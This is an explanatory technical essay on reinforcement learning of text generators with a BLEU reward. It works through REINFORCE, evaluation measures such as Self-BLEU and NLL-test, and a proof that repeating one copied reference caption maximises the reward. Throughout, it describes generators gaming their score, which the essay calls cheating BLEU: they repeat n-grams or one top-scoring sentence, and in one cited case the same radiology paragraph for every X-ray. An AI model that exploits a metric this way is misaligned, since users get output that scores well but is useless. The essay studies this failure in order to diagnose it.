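# Why training on a BLEU reward can drive a text generator to one repeated pattern

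## How a text generator is trained on examples and on scores

A neural text generator produces a sentence one piece at a time. At each step, a neural network assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The program draws one piece at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, which becomes the network's next input. Researchers train the network in two main ways. They can adjust it to make text that people wrote more probable, or they can have the network generate sentences, score each finished one, and adjust the network to make high-scoring sentences more probable. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are commonly trained on examples first and then on scores.

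BLEU is a common score for generated text. It is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how many of a sentence's short word sequences also occur in reference texts. In *Neural Text Generation*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) trained generators to raise their BLEU and found that the output "shares one single pattern". Explaining how a score could do that requires knowing what training on examples and training on scores each change in the network.

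### From raw numbers to a sentence

The pieces are tokens: words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list, the vocabulary. For a sentence y consisting of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole is the product of the probabilities of the steps, where the bar means "given":

p(y) = p(y₁) · p(y₂ | y₁) · p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) · … · p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The last token is a special end marker, and generation stops when the generator produces it. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) adds this marker to the vocabulary so that sentences can differ in length.

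The network does not produce probabilities directly. It produces one raw number for each token in the vocabulary, a logit, which can be positive or negative. A function called the softmax then converts the logits o into probabilities:

p(token j) = exp(oⱼ) / Σₖ exp(oₖ)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities are always positive and sum to 1, so raising one token's probability lowers the combined probability of the others.

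### Training on examples

The standard method is maximum likelihood training. It takes a human-written sentence and charges the network a loss for every token to which it gave less than full probability:

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, and the penalty grows without limit as the probability nears zero. Training adjusts the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers, written θ) in the direction that lowers L. At each position, this raises the logit of the token that the human writer used and lowers all the others. The earlier tokens in the formula always come from the human text, even where the network would have written something else. This is usually called teacher forcing (Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues, 2016, *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*). Lu and colleagues credit maximum likelihood with faster convergence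 and more robust training than competing methods.

Even so, two complaints grew stronger in 2015 and 2016. *Sequence-to-Sequence Learning as Beam-Search Optimization* (Wiseman and Rush, 2016) lists them as "exposure bias" and "loss-evaluation mismatch" and attributes both to *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015).

Exposure bias means that the network is never trained on input containing its own mistakes. In use, each token it writes becomes part of its input, so one strange choice can produce input unlike anything in the training text and make the next choice likely to be worse. Bengio and colleagues tried to fix this with scheduled sampling. For each token in training, they chose at random whether to feed the network the human writer's previous word or its own, and they raised the odds of using its own as training went on. On image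 captions this raised BLEU from 28.8 to 30.6 (papers often multiply the score by 100). Feeding the network only its own words from the start gave 11.2. Ranzato and colleagues pointed out a flaw in the method: the target is still the next word of the human sentence, even after the network has written something different. If the human sentence is "I took a long walk" and the network has already written "I took a walk", training pushes it to write "walk" again.

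Researchers still disagree about how much harm exposure bias does. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) measured a limited loss of quality that did not grow with the length of the text, and found that models often recovered from a bad start. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) replied that errors do accumulate, and that perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts human text, does not capture them. Newer models show a similar effect on long step-by-step tasks. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models did worse when their input contained their own past errors, and removing older turns from the input helped. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), this effect does not depend on model size, but it disappears when the model reasons at length before answering. These findings partly support the concern about exposure bias, but the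 original claim that errors compound with every word looks too strong as a general rule.

The mismatch complaint is easier to accept, because maximum likelihood grades single words against a reference, while researchers judge the finished product by a score for whole sentences. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) adds that the loss doesn't rank wrong outputs against each other. A nearly correct translation and gibberish are both absent from the training data. In a summarization experiment by Ranzato and colleagues, the generator reached a BLEU of 8.16 after training on examples alone and 9.32 after further training on BLEU. When they trained it on ROUGE-2 instead, a score for how many of the reference's word pairs the output contains, its BLEU was only 5.80.

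BLEU cannot simply replace the loss in gradient training. Each training step depends on how a small change in the network changes the loss, but BLEU applies to a finished string of words. RBC Borealis' *Tutorial #7* explains that one can compute the score of a given sentence but cannot alter the sentence smoothly to improve that score.

### Training on scores

Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only the value of the score, not its derivative. An agent takes actions according to a policy, receives rewards, and changes the policy to earn more. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) fits text generation into this scheme. The generator is the policy, the tokens written so far are the state, and choosing the next token is the action. The reward r(y) arrives once, when the sentence is complete. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes current models in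 the same terms, with the user's prompt added to the state.

The quantity to maximize is the expected reward, the average score of the sentences that the generator writes:

J(θ) = E[r(y)] = Σ p(y) r(y)

The sum runs over every possible sentence, and nobody can compute it. With 10,000 words in the vocabulary there are 10⁴⁰ sequences of ten words. The way out is to rewrite the gradient. Only p(y) depends on the parameters, and since ∇p = p ∇log p,

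∇J = Σ r(y) ∇p(y) = Σ p(y) r(y) ∇log p(y) = E[r(y) ∇log p(y)]

The right-hand side is again an average over the generator's own sentences, so a few sampled sentences are enough to estimate it. This is the idea behind REINFORCE, the algorithm of Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. After each sampled sentence it changes the parameters as follows:

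θ ← θ + α (r(y) − b) ∇log p(y)

Here α is the step size and b is the baseline, a reference value that the algorithm subtracts from the reward. Williams proved that with a constant step size, the average update points exactly along the gradient of the expected reward, though a single update may point in almost any direction.

The REINFORCE update becomes the maximum likelihood update if a human-written sentence replaces the sampled one and the factor r(y) − b is fixed at 1. Lu and colleagues similarly describe maximum likelihood as imitation learning with a constant reward of 1. In REINFORCE, the generator supplies its own examples, and the score determines how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of each one.

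Suppose a generator samples "a dog runs" and then the end marker. The sentence scores 0.6 and the baseline stands at 0.4, which leaves a multiplier of 0.2 for all four tokens. From the gradient formula in Ranzato and colleagues, the logit of each sampled token goes up by 0.2 × (1 − p), where p is its current probability, and the logit of every other token goes down by 0.2 times that token's own probability. Say that after "a" the network gave "man" 0.5, "dog" 0.3 and "car" 0.2. Their logits change by −0.10, +0.14 and −0.04, and the softmax turns the new logits into probabilities of 0.46, 0.35 and 0.19. If each of the other steps had a single alternative to the sampled token, the whole update looks like this:

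| Sampled token | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| dog | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| runs | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| end marker | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Whole sentence | 0.08 | 0.11 |

The example uses a step size of 1 and changes the logits directly. In a real network, the update changes parameters that all sentences share, so it also changes the probabilities of other sentences.

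The probability of "dog" rose here whether or not the word contributed to the good score, because the whole sentence received a single score. Some versions estimate a separate score for each token. Yu and colleagues do this by completing the sentence several times from each intermediate point and averaging the resulting scores. Lu and colleagues define their BLEU-trained generator with a per-token expectation of this kind.

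### What the baseline does

If the same sentence had scored 0.2, the multiplier would have been −0.2 and the sentence's probability would have dropped from 0.08 to about 0.06. Without a baseline, the multiplier would have been +0.2, and this poor sentence would have risen to 0.11, just as the good one did. BLEU is never negative, so with b = 0 a sampled sentence's own score never lowers its probability. Bad sentences become less likely only because better ones, when sampled, get larger increases. This gives the right result on average, but it can take very many samples.

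Subtracting a baseline b leaves the average update unchanged. Its contribution is E[b ∇log p(y)] = b ∇Σ p(y), which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. This argument holds only if b does not depend on the sampled sentence. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) warns that breaking this condition biases the gradient and can lead training to a worse result. A baseline also leaves the objective J unchanged, so it can make training less noisy but cannot change which generator scores highest on J.

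Williams suggested using a running average of past rewards as the baseline, but conceded that the theory gave no reason to prefer one baseline to another. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a later result that, under suitable conditions, the expected reward for the given prompt is the least noisy baseline. Most methods used in practice estimate this expected reward. The Google translation system averaged the rewards of 15 sampled translations of the same sentence. PPO, a widely used successor to REINFORCE, trains a second network to predict the reward. GRPO, a method for language models, takes the mean reward over a group of answers to one prompt. Each answer's own reward is included in that mean, which on average only shortens the step slightly. Researchers call the difference between reward and baseline the advantage, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025)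 uses this term to extend Williams's rule to current systems.

The estimates remain noisy even with a baseline. Bahdanau and colleagues thought the variance of REINFORCE was high enough to justify a separate network, the critic, that predicts the final score for each candidate next token. They accepted some bias in exchange for lower variance, since the critic's predictions are imperfect.

### With and without an input

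Most of the early work on training with scores dealt with conditional generation, in which the generator receives an input x, such as a German sentence or a photograph, and writes a text to match. Every probability above is then also conditioned on x. The network needs little change. In the simplest design that Bahdanau and colleagues describe, the input just sets the network's starting state. The reward changes more, because each input has its own reference. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2018), the reward is the BLEU of the output against the correct translation of that sentence, so a generator that produced the same English sentence for every German one would score badly on almost all of them.

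In unconditional generation, the generator has no input and starts from the same state each time. The aim is to produce varied sentences that resemble some body of text. Lu and colleagues, who call this "control-free" generation, used captions from an image dataset without the images. Without an input, there is no particular sentence to compare the output with, so BLEU has to measure it against a collection of reference texts. As long as that collection stays fixed, a sentence earns the same reward every time the generator writes it, and J contains no term for variety. The single pattern that Lu and colleagues reported came from unconditional generators.

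## The reported failure of PG-BLEU

In a survey of text generators, Lu and colleagues spent two sentences on how training on a BLEU reward led to a single repeated pattern. They called this method PG-BLEU, where PG stands for policy gradient, the family of methods that includes REINFORCE. They blamed a local optimum, meaning a setting of the generator that no small change improves, although a distant setting would get a higher reward. They left PG-BLEU out of their results.

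The experiments that Lu and colleagues reported used short image captions from the COCO collection (10,000 for training and 10,000 for testing) and longer sentences from news articles (200,000 for training and 10,000 for testing). They do not say whether the pattern appeared in the captions, the news or both. They print no PG-BLEU samples, scores or learning curves, so a reader cannot tell whether the generator repeated one sentence word for word or kept a template and changed the nouns.

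The missing BLEU score is the biggest gap, because without it readers can't tell whether the generator had stopped at a local optimum while a higher reward was available. If the repeated sentence scored 0.4, the local-optimum explanation may well be right. But if it scored close to 1, the training had done what the researchers asked by nearly maximizing the reward.

It is also unclear whether PG-BLEU was pretrained. Most of the survey's other models were generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which the generator trains against a second network that learns to tell real text from generated text. Lu and colleagues gave their GANs 80 epochs (passes through the training data) of maximum likelihood training before 100 epochs of adversarial training, but PG-BLEU is not a GAN, so this description does not cover it. They probably pretrained it too, because they remark elsewhere in the survey that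 methods like PG-BLEU usually include such pretraining. Their report is therefore not evidence that the collapse came from skipping pretraining.

I would still expect the observation itself to be sound.

Three of the survey's authors had run PG-BLEU two years earlier in *SeqGAN*, so the method was not new to them. Related systems often failed in a similar way. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) found that most official implementations of GANs for text were prone to extreme mode collapse, in which nearly all of a generator's samples are alike.

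### An earlier test that reported no collapse

Yu and colleagues had used PG-BLEU as a baseline for SeqGAN, their adversarial generator. In their main test, a neural network with random parameters, called the oracle, generated 10,000 sequences of 20 tokens in place of human text. These sequences were both the training data and the references for BLEU.

An oracle of this kind has one great advantage over a human author: it assigns an exact probability to any sequence. Yu and colleagues drew 100,000 sequences from each trained generator and averaged the negative logarithm of the probability that the oracle gave them. They called this measure NLL-oracle, and lower values are better:

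NLL-oracle = −E[log p_oracle(y)], with y drawn from the generator

| Generator | NLL-oracle |
|---|---|
| Random tokens | 10.310 |
| Maximum likelihood | 9.038 |
| Scheduled sampling | 8.985 |
| PG-BLEU | 8.946 |
| SeqGAN | 8.736 |

Yu and colleagues reported that PG-BLEU did slightly better than maximum likelihood, and they mentioned no collapse. Their learning curves mark a pretraining phase for PG-BLEU, so the starting point is known in this case. Their later tests on Chinese poems, political speeches and folk tunes compared SeqGAN only with maximum likelihood, not with PG-BLEU.

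### Why NLL-oracle can miss a collapse

NLL-oracle is an average over the generator's own samples, and it does not depend on whether those samples differ from one another. Suppose the oracle can write only four sentences, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A perfect generator copies those probabilities. A nearly collapsed one writes the first sentence 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. The collapsed generator gets the better NLL-oracle:

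| Generator | NLL-oracle | NLL-test |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the oracle exactly | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Writes one sentence 97% of the time | 0.94 | 2.78 |

The last column shows a measure that Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, a platform for comparing text generators, introduced as the counterpart of NLL-oracle. It swaps the two roles. The sentences come from the real data, and the generator supplies the probabilities:

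NLL-test = −E[log p_generator(y)], with y drawn from the real data

A generator that gives almost no probability to most real sentences receives a large penalty for each of them. In the example, the nearly collapsed generator scores more than twice as badly as the perfect one. The two measures work best together, and researchers also pair them outside text generation. *SCORENF* (2025), which concerns a different family of generators, treats a poor fit to real data combined with a good score on the generator's own samples as the sign of mode collapse.

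Caccia and colleagues showed the extent of the problem on the synthetic task by lowering the temperature of a generator trained by maximum likelihood. Temperature is a number that divides the logits before the softmax. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely token, and near zero the generator writes the same sequence every time. At the normal temperature of 1, the generator had an NLL-oracle of 9.40. At 0.4 it reached 5.50, and at 0.001 it reached 4.58, far better than the 8.74 they list for SeqGAN. The scores improved only because the output became less varied, with no improvement in the generator's training, and they describe the measure as "entirely blind to diversity".

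These figures suggest that PG-BLEU did not collapse onto a sequence that is very likely under the oracle, because its score should then have been far below 8.946. But BLEU rewards overlap with the references, which is not the same as probability under the oracle, so the generator could have collapsed onto a sequence of middling probability and scored about 8.9. A generator that kept its variety could also have scored about 8.9, so the score doesn't show which of the two happened.

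In *CoT*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2018) reported both NLL-oracle and NLL-test for a similar synthetic test. Compared with maximum likelihood, SeqGAN improved NLL-oracle from 9.08 to 8.68, but its final NLL-test worsened from 8.97 to 10.10. RankGAN, a variant whose second network ranks sentences instead of classifying them, had a better NLL-oracle than SeqGAN, at 8.37, and a worse NLL-test, at 11.19. The comparison did not include PG-BLEU, so these numbers don't show whether its small gain in 2016 also came with a worse NLL-test.

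### What a measured collapse looks like

NLL-test requires access to the generator's probabilities. Zhu and colleagues also proposed Self-BLEU, which needs only the generator's output. It computes BLEU for each generated sentence, using all the others as references, and averages the scores. If all the sentences are identical, Self-BLEU is 1.

Lu and colleagues reported Self-BLEU for the models that they kept in their survey. The clearest collapse belongs to TextGAN, a generator trained to match numerical features of real text. The scores below count word sequences of up to five words:

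| Generator | News: BLEU | News: Self-BLEU | Captions: BLEU | Captions: Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.189 | 0.408 |
| SeqGAN | 0.086 | 0.265 | 0.180 | 0.489 |
| TextGAN | 0.133 | 0.962 | 0.207 | 0.746 |

On news, TextGAN and maximum likelihood have the same BLEU against the test data, but TextGAN's Self-BLEU is 0.962 and maximum likelihood's is 0.171. BLEU alone does not show that TextGAN wrote nearly the same phrases again and again. On captions, TextGAN has the highest BLEU of all seven models in the survey.

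A Self-BLEU score also needs a comparison from the same data. Captions are short and similar in structure, so a model trained by maximum likelihood scores 0.408 on them without any collapse. A score of 0.4 on news would be more worrying. The number of samples also affects the score, because each additional sentence is another reference that the others can match.

Lu and colleagues computed Self-BLEU for seven other models but not for PG-BLEU. The omission is unfortunate because a score would have added a measurement to the remark about a single pattern.

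### Repetition across samples and within a sentence

The phrase "repeated pattern" can describe two different faults. A generator may produce nearly the same sentence across thousands of samples, such as "a man is sitting on a bench" and then "a man is sitting on a chair". Each sentence is fine on its own, so the fault appears only when one compares them. Another generator may repeat a word within a single sentence, as in "a dog dog dog dog on a", and its next sample may repeat a different word.

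Lu and colleagues described a pattern that the generated texts share, so they meant repetition across samples, which Self-BLEU measures. Self-BLEU can miss repetition within a single sample. If each sentence loops on a different word, the sentences share few word sequences and Self-BLEU stays low.

*OptiGAN* (Hossam, Le and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways a generator can cheat BLEU. The generator can repeat a few matching word sequences within a sentence, as happened in the paper's own experiment, or it can produce only one or a few good sentences.

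### Later trials of BLEU as a reward

No published replication of the original experiment appears to include both PG-BLEU samples and a measure of how similar they are to one another. Hossam and colleagues came closest, training unconditional generators on the same two kinds of text, captions and news. Their model, OptiGAN, combines adversarial training with a BLEU reward, and they also trained a version without the adversarial part for comparison.

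The version trained with a BLEU reward had the highest BLEU of the four models tested. Its average score on captions, counting sequences of up to four words, was 40.65 out of 100, against 34.34 for a version with adversarial training and no BLEU reward. Its results also varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of 7.15 against 0.86. The printed samples are mostly nonsense. Several contain repetitive strings of "i" and apostrophes, but they begin differently and go on to different words, so the samples do not share a single template.

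Hossam and colleagues' likelihood figures support the same conclusion. They measured how well each generator predicts real text, as NLL-test does, and the BLEU-trained version was only moderately worse than the adversarial one, with 0.803 against 0.735 on captions and 2.267 against 2.234 on news. A generator that had put nearly all its probability on one sentence would have done far worse. BLEU alone seems unlikely to have taught a generator to predict real captions this well, so some maximum likelihood training probably played a part. They do not state whether they pretrained the text generators.

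Xu, Ren and colleagues (2018) published counts of distinct output for PG-BLEU in *Diversity-Promoting GAN*. In their conditional tasks, the generator continued a restaurant or food review from its first sentence, or answered a line of film dialogue. They pretrained PG-BLEU for 10 epochs and compared it with maximum likelihood training alone.

| Distinct sentences generated | Maximum likelihood | PG-BLEU |
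|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 3,900 | 3,100 |
| Amazon reviews | 2,600 | 2,300 |
| Film dialogue | 4,100 | 3,300 |

PG-BLEU lost between about a tenth and a fifth of its distinct sentences, but it still wrote thousands of them. Three annotators ranked 200 outputs per task without knowing which system had written them. They placed PG-BLEU clearly behind maximum likelihood for diversity on both kinds of review and level with it on dialogue. The printed examples are dull under either method. Given a review that praised a restaurant's service and ambience, both generators wrote "Food is very good." Xu and colleagues attribute the weaker result to most generated texts scoring so low on BLEU that the generator had little to learn from. Their explanation, which they did not test separately, differs from the local optimum proposed by Lu and colleagues.

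A second report of collapse comes from Texar's *Seq2seq Model with Policy Gradient Training*, the documentation for a code example that trains a generator on BLEU without pretraining, either on a toy copying task or on German-to-English translation. The developers say the model "collapsed very quickly" and advise pretraining in practice. They give no samples or scores and do not define "collapsed", which could mean one repeated sentence or gibberish. The contrast with Xu and colleagues' pretrained generators suggests that pretraining may matter, and Yu and colleagues had also found that SeqGAN learned slowly and unstably after too little pretraining. But the Texar example and the review experiments also differ in task, data and code, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of pretraining.

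## What BLEU rewards, and why one sentence can earn the maximum

Lu and colleagues thought PG-BLEU's single pattern was a local optimum. If so, some other generator would have earned a higher reward. Whether such a generator exists depends on how BLEU scores a sentence and which texts serve as references.

### How BLEU scores a sentence

BLEU counts n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. For each length n, usually from 1 to 4, it computes a precision pₙ, the share of the n-grams in a candidate sentence that also occur in the references. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the precision of a candidate h as

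pₙ = Σ min(count of g in h, highest count of g in any one reference) / Σ count of g in h

Both sums run over the distinct n-grams g in h. The minimum in the numerator is the clipping step. If a candidate contains "a" five times and the most any single reference contains it is three times, only three count as matches.

BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP:

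BLEU = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if |h| ≥ |r|, and exp(1 − |r|/|h|) if |h| < |r|

|h| is the candidate's length, and |r| is the length of the reference closest to it in length. Without the penalty, a generator could score well by writing a few words likely to match a reference and then stopping. This version with four precisions is BLEU-4. BLEU-2 instead takes the square root of the product of p₁ and p₂.

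### The whole corpus as the reference

An unconditional generator has no input to determine which reference its output should be compared with, so PG-BLEU scores each sample against the whole training set. Yu and colleagues also used the entire test set as references when they evaluated generated poems and speeches, because the task provides only examples of good text, whose patterns the model must learn. Using one reference per output would have worked badly anyway, because open-ended text often scores near zero against a single reference even when it is good, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*.

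A corpus of three captions is enough to show what follows from this choice:

- a man riding a wave on a surfboard
- a man is sitting on a bench
- a dog on a beach

The table gives the clipped precisions of four candidates against all three captions. Every candidate is the same length as one of the captions, so the brevity penalty is always 1.

| Candidate | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
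| a man riding a wave on a surfboard | 8/8 | 7/7 | 6/6 | 5/5 | 1 |
| a man riding a wave on a bench | 8/8 | 7/7 | 6/6 | 4/5 | 0.946 |
| a man on a bench | 5/5 | 3/4 | 1/3 | 0/2 | 0 |
| a a a a a | 3/5 | 0/4 | 0/3 | 0/2 | 0 |

The copied caption gets a perfect score. The caption about a man surfing on a bench gets a BLEU-4 of 0.8^(1/4), or about 0.946, because "wave on a bench" is its only n-gram that doesn't appear in the corpus. "A man on a bench" is a better caption by human standards, but although its BLEU-2 is 0.866, its BLEU-4 is 0 because neither of its four-word sequences appears in the corpus.

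In the last row, clipping limits the credit for "a" to three of five, and no caption contains "a a". BLEU therefore gives a low score to a sentence that repeats one word. But it does not penalise a generator that writes the same good sentence a thousand times, because it scores each sentence separately and resets the clipped counts each time. Corpus-level BLEU pools the counts of many outputs before dividing, but it also clips them one sentence at a time, so a thousand copies of a caption still score 1.

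Budhkar, Vishnubhotla and colleagues (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries*, criticize BLEU because a collapsed generator that produces only one sentence from the corpus scores 100%. They also object that BLEU gives a lower score to a grammatical sentence if it contains n-grams that the corpus lacks, as with the sentence about the man on the bench. They still used BLEU to keep their results comparable with other papers.

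### Other strings with a perfect score

An incomplete caption can also score 1. "A man riding a wave on a" lacks its last word, but the first caption contains all of its n-grams, and it is as long as the seven-word second caption, so it gets no brevity penalty. If BLEU uses the shorter reference when two are equally close in length, 17 strings score 1 against this small corpus: the three captions and 14 fragments of them. The four-word fragment "a man riding a" scores 0.78 because it is shorter than every caption.

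With a larger corpus, some sentences that are not in it also earn the maximum. If we add the caption "a dog riding a wave at sunset", then "a man riding a wave at sunset" scores 1, although it is not a caption itself, because each of its four-word sequences occurs in one of the two captions. Several variants of a template with changing nouns could therefore score 1, and Lu and colleagues' "pattern" may have been such a template.

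Ordinary human writing scores much lower than a sentence copied from the reference set. Caccia and colleagues scored real training captions against a separate set of test captions and got a BLEU-4 of 0.34, compared with 0.38 for news sentences. So a generator that writes new captions exactly as people do could expect roughly a third of the reward it would get for repeating a reference caption.

Text can score as high on BLEU as human writing without being as good. When Caccia and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a maximum likelihood generator until its BLEU equalled that of real text, the samples had little content. To get consistently good samples, they had to lower the temperature until BLEU-5, which counts sequences of up to five words, was twice that of real text. *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation* (2018) reports the related weakness that BLEU changed little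 when words were missing from sentences and more when words had changed places.

### Smoothing

An unsmoothed BLEU-4 of 0 says very little about a sentence. The geometric mean multiplies the precisions, so a single zero wipes out everything the shorter n-grams earned. The problem hardly arises in BLEU's original use, which was to score whole documents, where at least one four-word sequence nearly always matches. Chen and Cherry (2014), in *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU*, compared seven ways of repairing the score for single sentences. One replaces a match count of zero with a small constant, which they set to 0.1. Another adds 1 to both the matches and the total for sequences of two or more words. Applied to the candidates above, these two methods give the following scores:

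| Candidate | Unsmoothed | Small constant | Add one |
|---|---|---|---|
| a man riding a wave on a surfboard | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a man riding a wave on a bench | 0.946 | 0.946 | 0.955 |
| a man on a bench | 0 | 0.334 | 0.604 |
| a a a a a | 0 | 0.071 | 0.316 |

Smoothing gives the sensible short caption and the string of "a"s different scores. This matters for training because a generator can't learn which of two sentences is better if both score 0. Under either method, a copied caption still scores 1, the maximum.

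Smoothing modestly improves BLEU as an evaluation metric. Chen and Cherry measured how often BLEU and human judges agreed on which of two translations was better, using a correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. For translations into English, the correlation was 0.165 without smoothing and between 0.224 and 0.236 with it. When they used the same scores to tune translation systems, the smoothing methods produced very similar results, and leaving out smoothing did little harm. But those systems already wrote plausible translations, so the comparison is weak evidence about a generator whose early samples match almost nothing in the reference text.

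Lu and colleagues' definition of PG-BLEU doesn't specify the maximum n-gram length or the smoothing method. Both choices change how much reward a mediocre sentence gets, but they don't affect the argument below, which requires only that a copied caption can earn the top score.

### Why one caption is a global optimum

If the references are fixed, each sentence y has a fixed BLEU score r(y), so the expected reward J = Σ p(y) r(y) is linear in the sentence probabilities p(y). For example, moving 1% of the total probability from a sentence that scores 0.4 to one that scores 0.9 raises J by 0.005, regardless of the probabilities of the other sentences.

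Let M be the highest score that any sentence can get. With the corpus as reference, M is 1. Because the probabilities sum to 1, the gap between the maximum and the expected reward is

M − J = Σ p(y) (M − r(y))

No term in this sum can be negative, so the sum is zero exactly when every sentence with a positive probability scores M. A generator therefore earns the maximum exactly when it writes only top-scoring sentences, however it divides its probability among them.

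A generator that always writes "a man riding a wave on a surfboard" is therefore a global optimum. So is one that writes each of the three captions a third of the time, and so is one that writes only the broken-off "a man riding a wave on a". Any mixture of the 17 perfect strings earns the same expected reward of 1. (A softmax never outputs a probability of exactly zero, so a real network can only get arbitrarily close to 1.) The per-token rewards in Lu and colleagues' version are averages of the same final score, so they do not change the maximum.

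The same tie occurs with realistic corpora. A generator that reproduced the whole caption corpus would have an expected reward of 1, and its output would be as varied as the captions, for which Caccia and colleagues measured a Self-BLEU of 0.58 on sequences of up to four words. A generator that always repeated one of those captions would also have an expected reward of 1, but its Self-BLEU would be 1. Because the rewards are equal, whether a generator collapses depends on the training updates.

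Varying the output among sentences that score 1 leaves the expected reward unchanged, but adding any sentence that scores lower reduces it. A generator that produces the three captions 90% of the time and "a man on a bench" 10% of the time has an expected reward of 0.9, because the new sentence scores 0 without smoothing. Dropping that sentence would raise the expected reward to 1.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) reach the same result for language models in general in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The optimal model puts all of its probability on the sequence with the highest reward, or only on the tied sequences if several share it. They conclude that simple reward maximization "unavoidably" leads to what they call distribution collapse. If collapse means repeating a single sentence, that is too strong for BLEU with thousands of references, because thousands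 of captions tie for the highest reward. The conclusion fits better when the reward comes from a neural network trained to predict human preferences. Such a network rarely gives two sentences exactly the same score, so the optimal generator will normally write only one sentence.

Korbak and colleagues also separate this problem from two others that often accompany it. A generator may try too few different sentences, or the score may measure the wrong thing. Even if the reward matched human preferences perfectly and training sampled every possible sentence equally often, the best policy would still write only the top-scoring output. Replacing BLEU with a better score for single sentences would therefore improve the sentence that a collapsed generator repeats, but repeating it would still be optimal.

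### What maximum likelihood asks for instead

Maximum likelihood training has a different optimum, even on the same three captions. Let q(y) be the share of the training data that consists of sentence y. The average loss per sentence is

L = −Σ q(y) log p(y)

The lowest possible loss comes from p = q, and any other choice of p adds an amount

Σ q(y) log(q(y) / p(y))

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Korbak and colleagues describe standard supervised training as minimizing the divergence from the training data. The logarithm heavily penalizes a generator that gives any caption in the data a probability near zero, however good its other sentences are.

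| Probabilities of the three captions | Expected BLEU | Maximum likelihood loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | 1.10 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1 | 3.08 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | infinite |

All three generators earn the same BLEU reward, but the one that writes each caption as often as it occurs in the data gives that data the highest likelihood.

Maximum likelihood differs from a BLEU reward in encouraging variety, but it does not prevent copying. On a finite training set, the generator with the lowest loss has memorized the set and reproduces each sentence as often as it appears there. It also earns a BLEU reward of 1. Measures designed to capture variety can also fail to penalize copying. *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation* acknowledges that a model that memorized its training set and sampled from it evenly would score perfectly on the metrics it proposes.

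In practice, maximum likelihood training stops far short of that point. Zhu and colleagues trained such a generator on 10,000 captions and measured a BLEU-4 of 0.570 against the training captions and 0.305 against the test captions. If PG-BLEU started from a similar generator and used the same kind of score, its reward could still rise by about 0.43, and copying training captions would be one way to gain all of it.

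### One reference for each input

The argument depends on every output facing the same references. Translation breaks that condition, because the score r(x, y) now depends on the source sentence x as well as the output y. If q(x) is the probability of encountering source x, the expected reward becomes

J = Σ q(x) Σ p(y | x) r(x, y)

The inner sum is linear in the probabilities of the outputs for one source, so the earlier proof applies to each source separately. For each source, the best generator puts all its probability on the top-scoring outputs, which differ from source to source.

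Suppose the three captions are now the reference translations of three equally common German sentences. A generator that outputs "a man riding a wave on a surfboard" for every source scores 1 on the first. On the other two, it shares no three-word sequence with the reference, so its unsmoothed BLEU-4 is 0 and its average is 1/3. A generator that gives each source its reference translation averages 1, so using a single sentence for all inputs is no longer optimal. With a thousand unrelated sources, the single sentence would average close to 0.001.

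Using a single reference also rules out nearly all of the other perfect strings. A candidate must be at least as long as the reference to avoid the brevity penalty. It cannot be longer, because a p₁ of 1 requires that it use no word more often than the reference does. All of its n-grams up to four words must also match, which leaves only the reference unless some three-word sequence occurs in it more than once. "A man riding a wave on a", which was perfect against the corpus, scores 0.87 against the surfing caption alone.

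The generator is left with one output per input. A translation system that always translates a given sentence the same way has no variety in the strict sense, but most users would not complain. Korbak and colleagues accept that there is a case for keeping only the best output in translation or summarization. They still see value in keeping a full distribution, because it shows how uncertain the model is and because methods that compare several outputs often find a better one than the model's most likely output.

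When the reward depends on the input, a generator can score higher by writing different outputs for different inputs. This may partly explain why Xu and colleagues' pretrained PG-BLEU generators kept most of their distinct sentences.

The protection weakens when the references resemble one another. Harzig, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Data Bias Problems for Chest X-ray Image Report Generation*, worked with 3,955 radiology reports, most of which describe healthy patients in stock phrases. The sentence "no acute cardiopulmonary abnormality" occurs 947 times. They trained their models on the report text and used BLEU only to compare versions saved during training. For one model, the version with the highest BLEU-4 wrote the same paragraph for every X-ray. Such a report is useless to a doctor, so they considered only versions that produced at least four different opening sentences.

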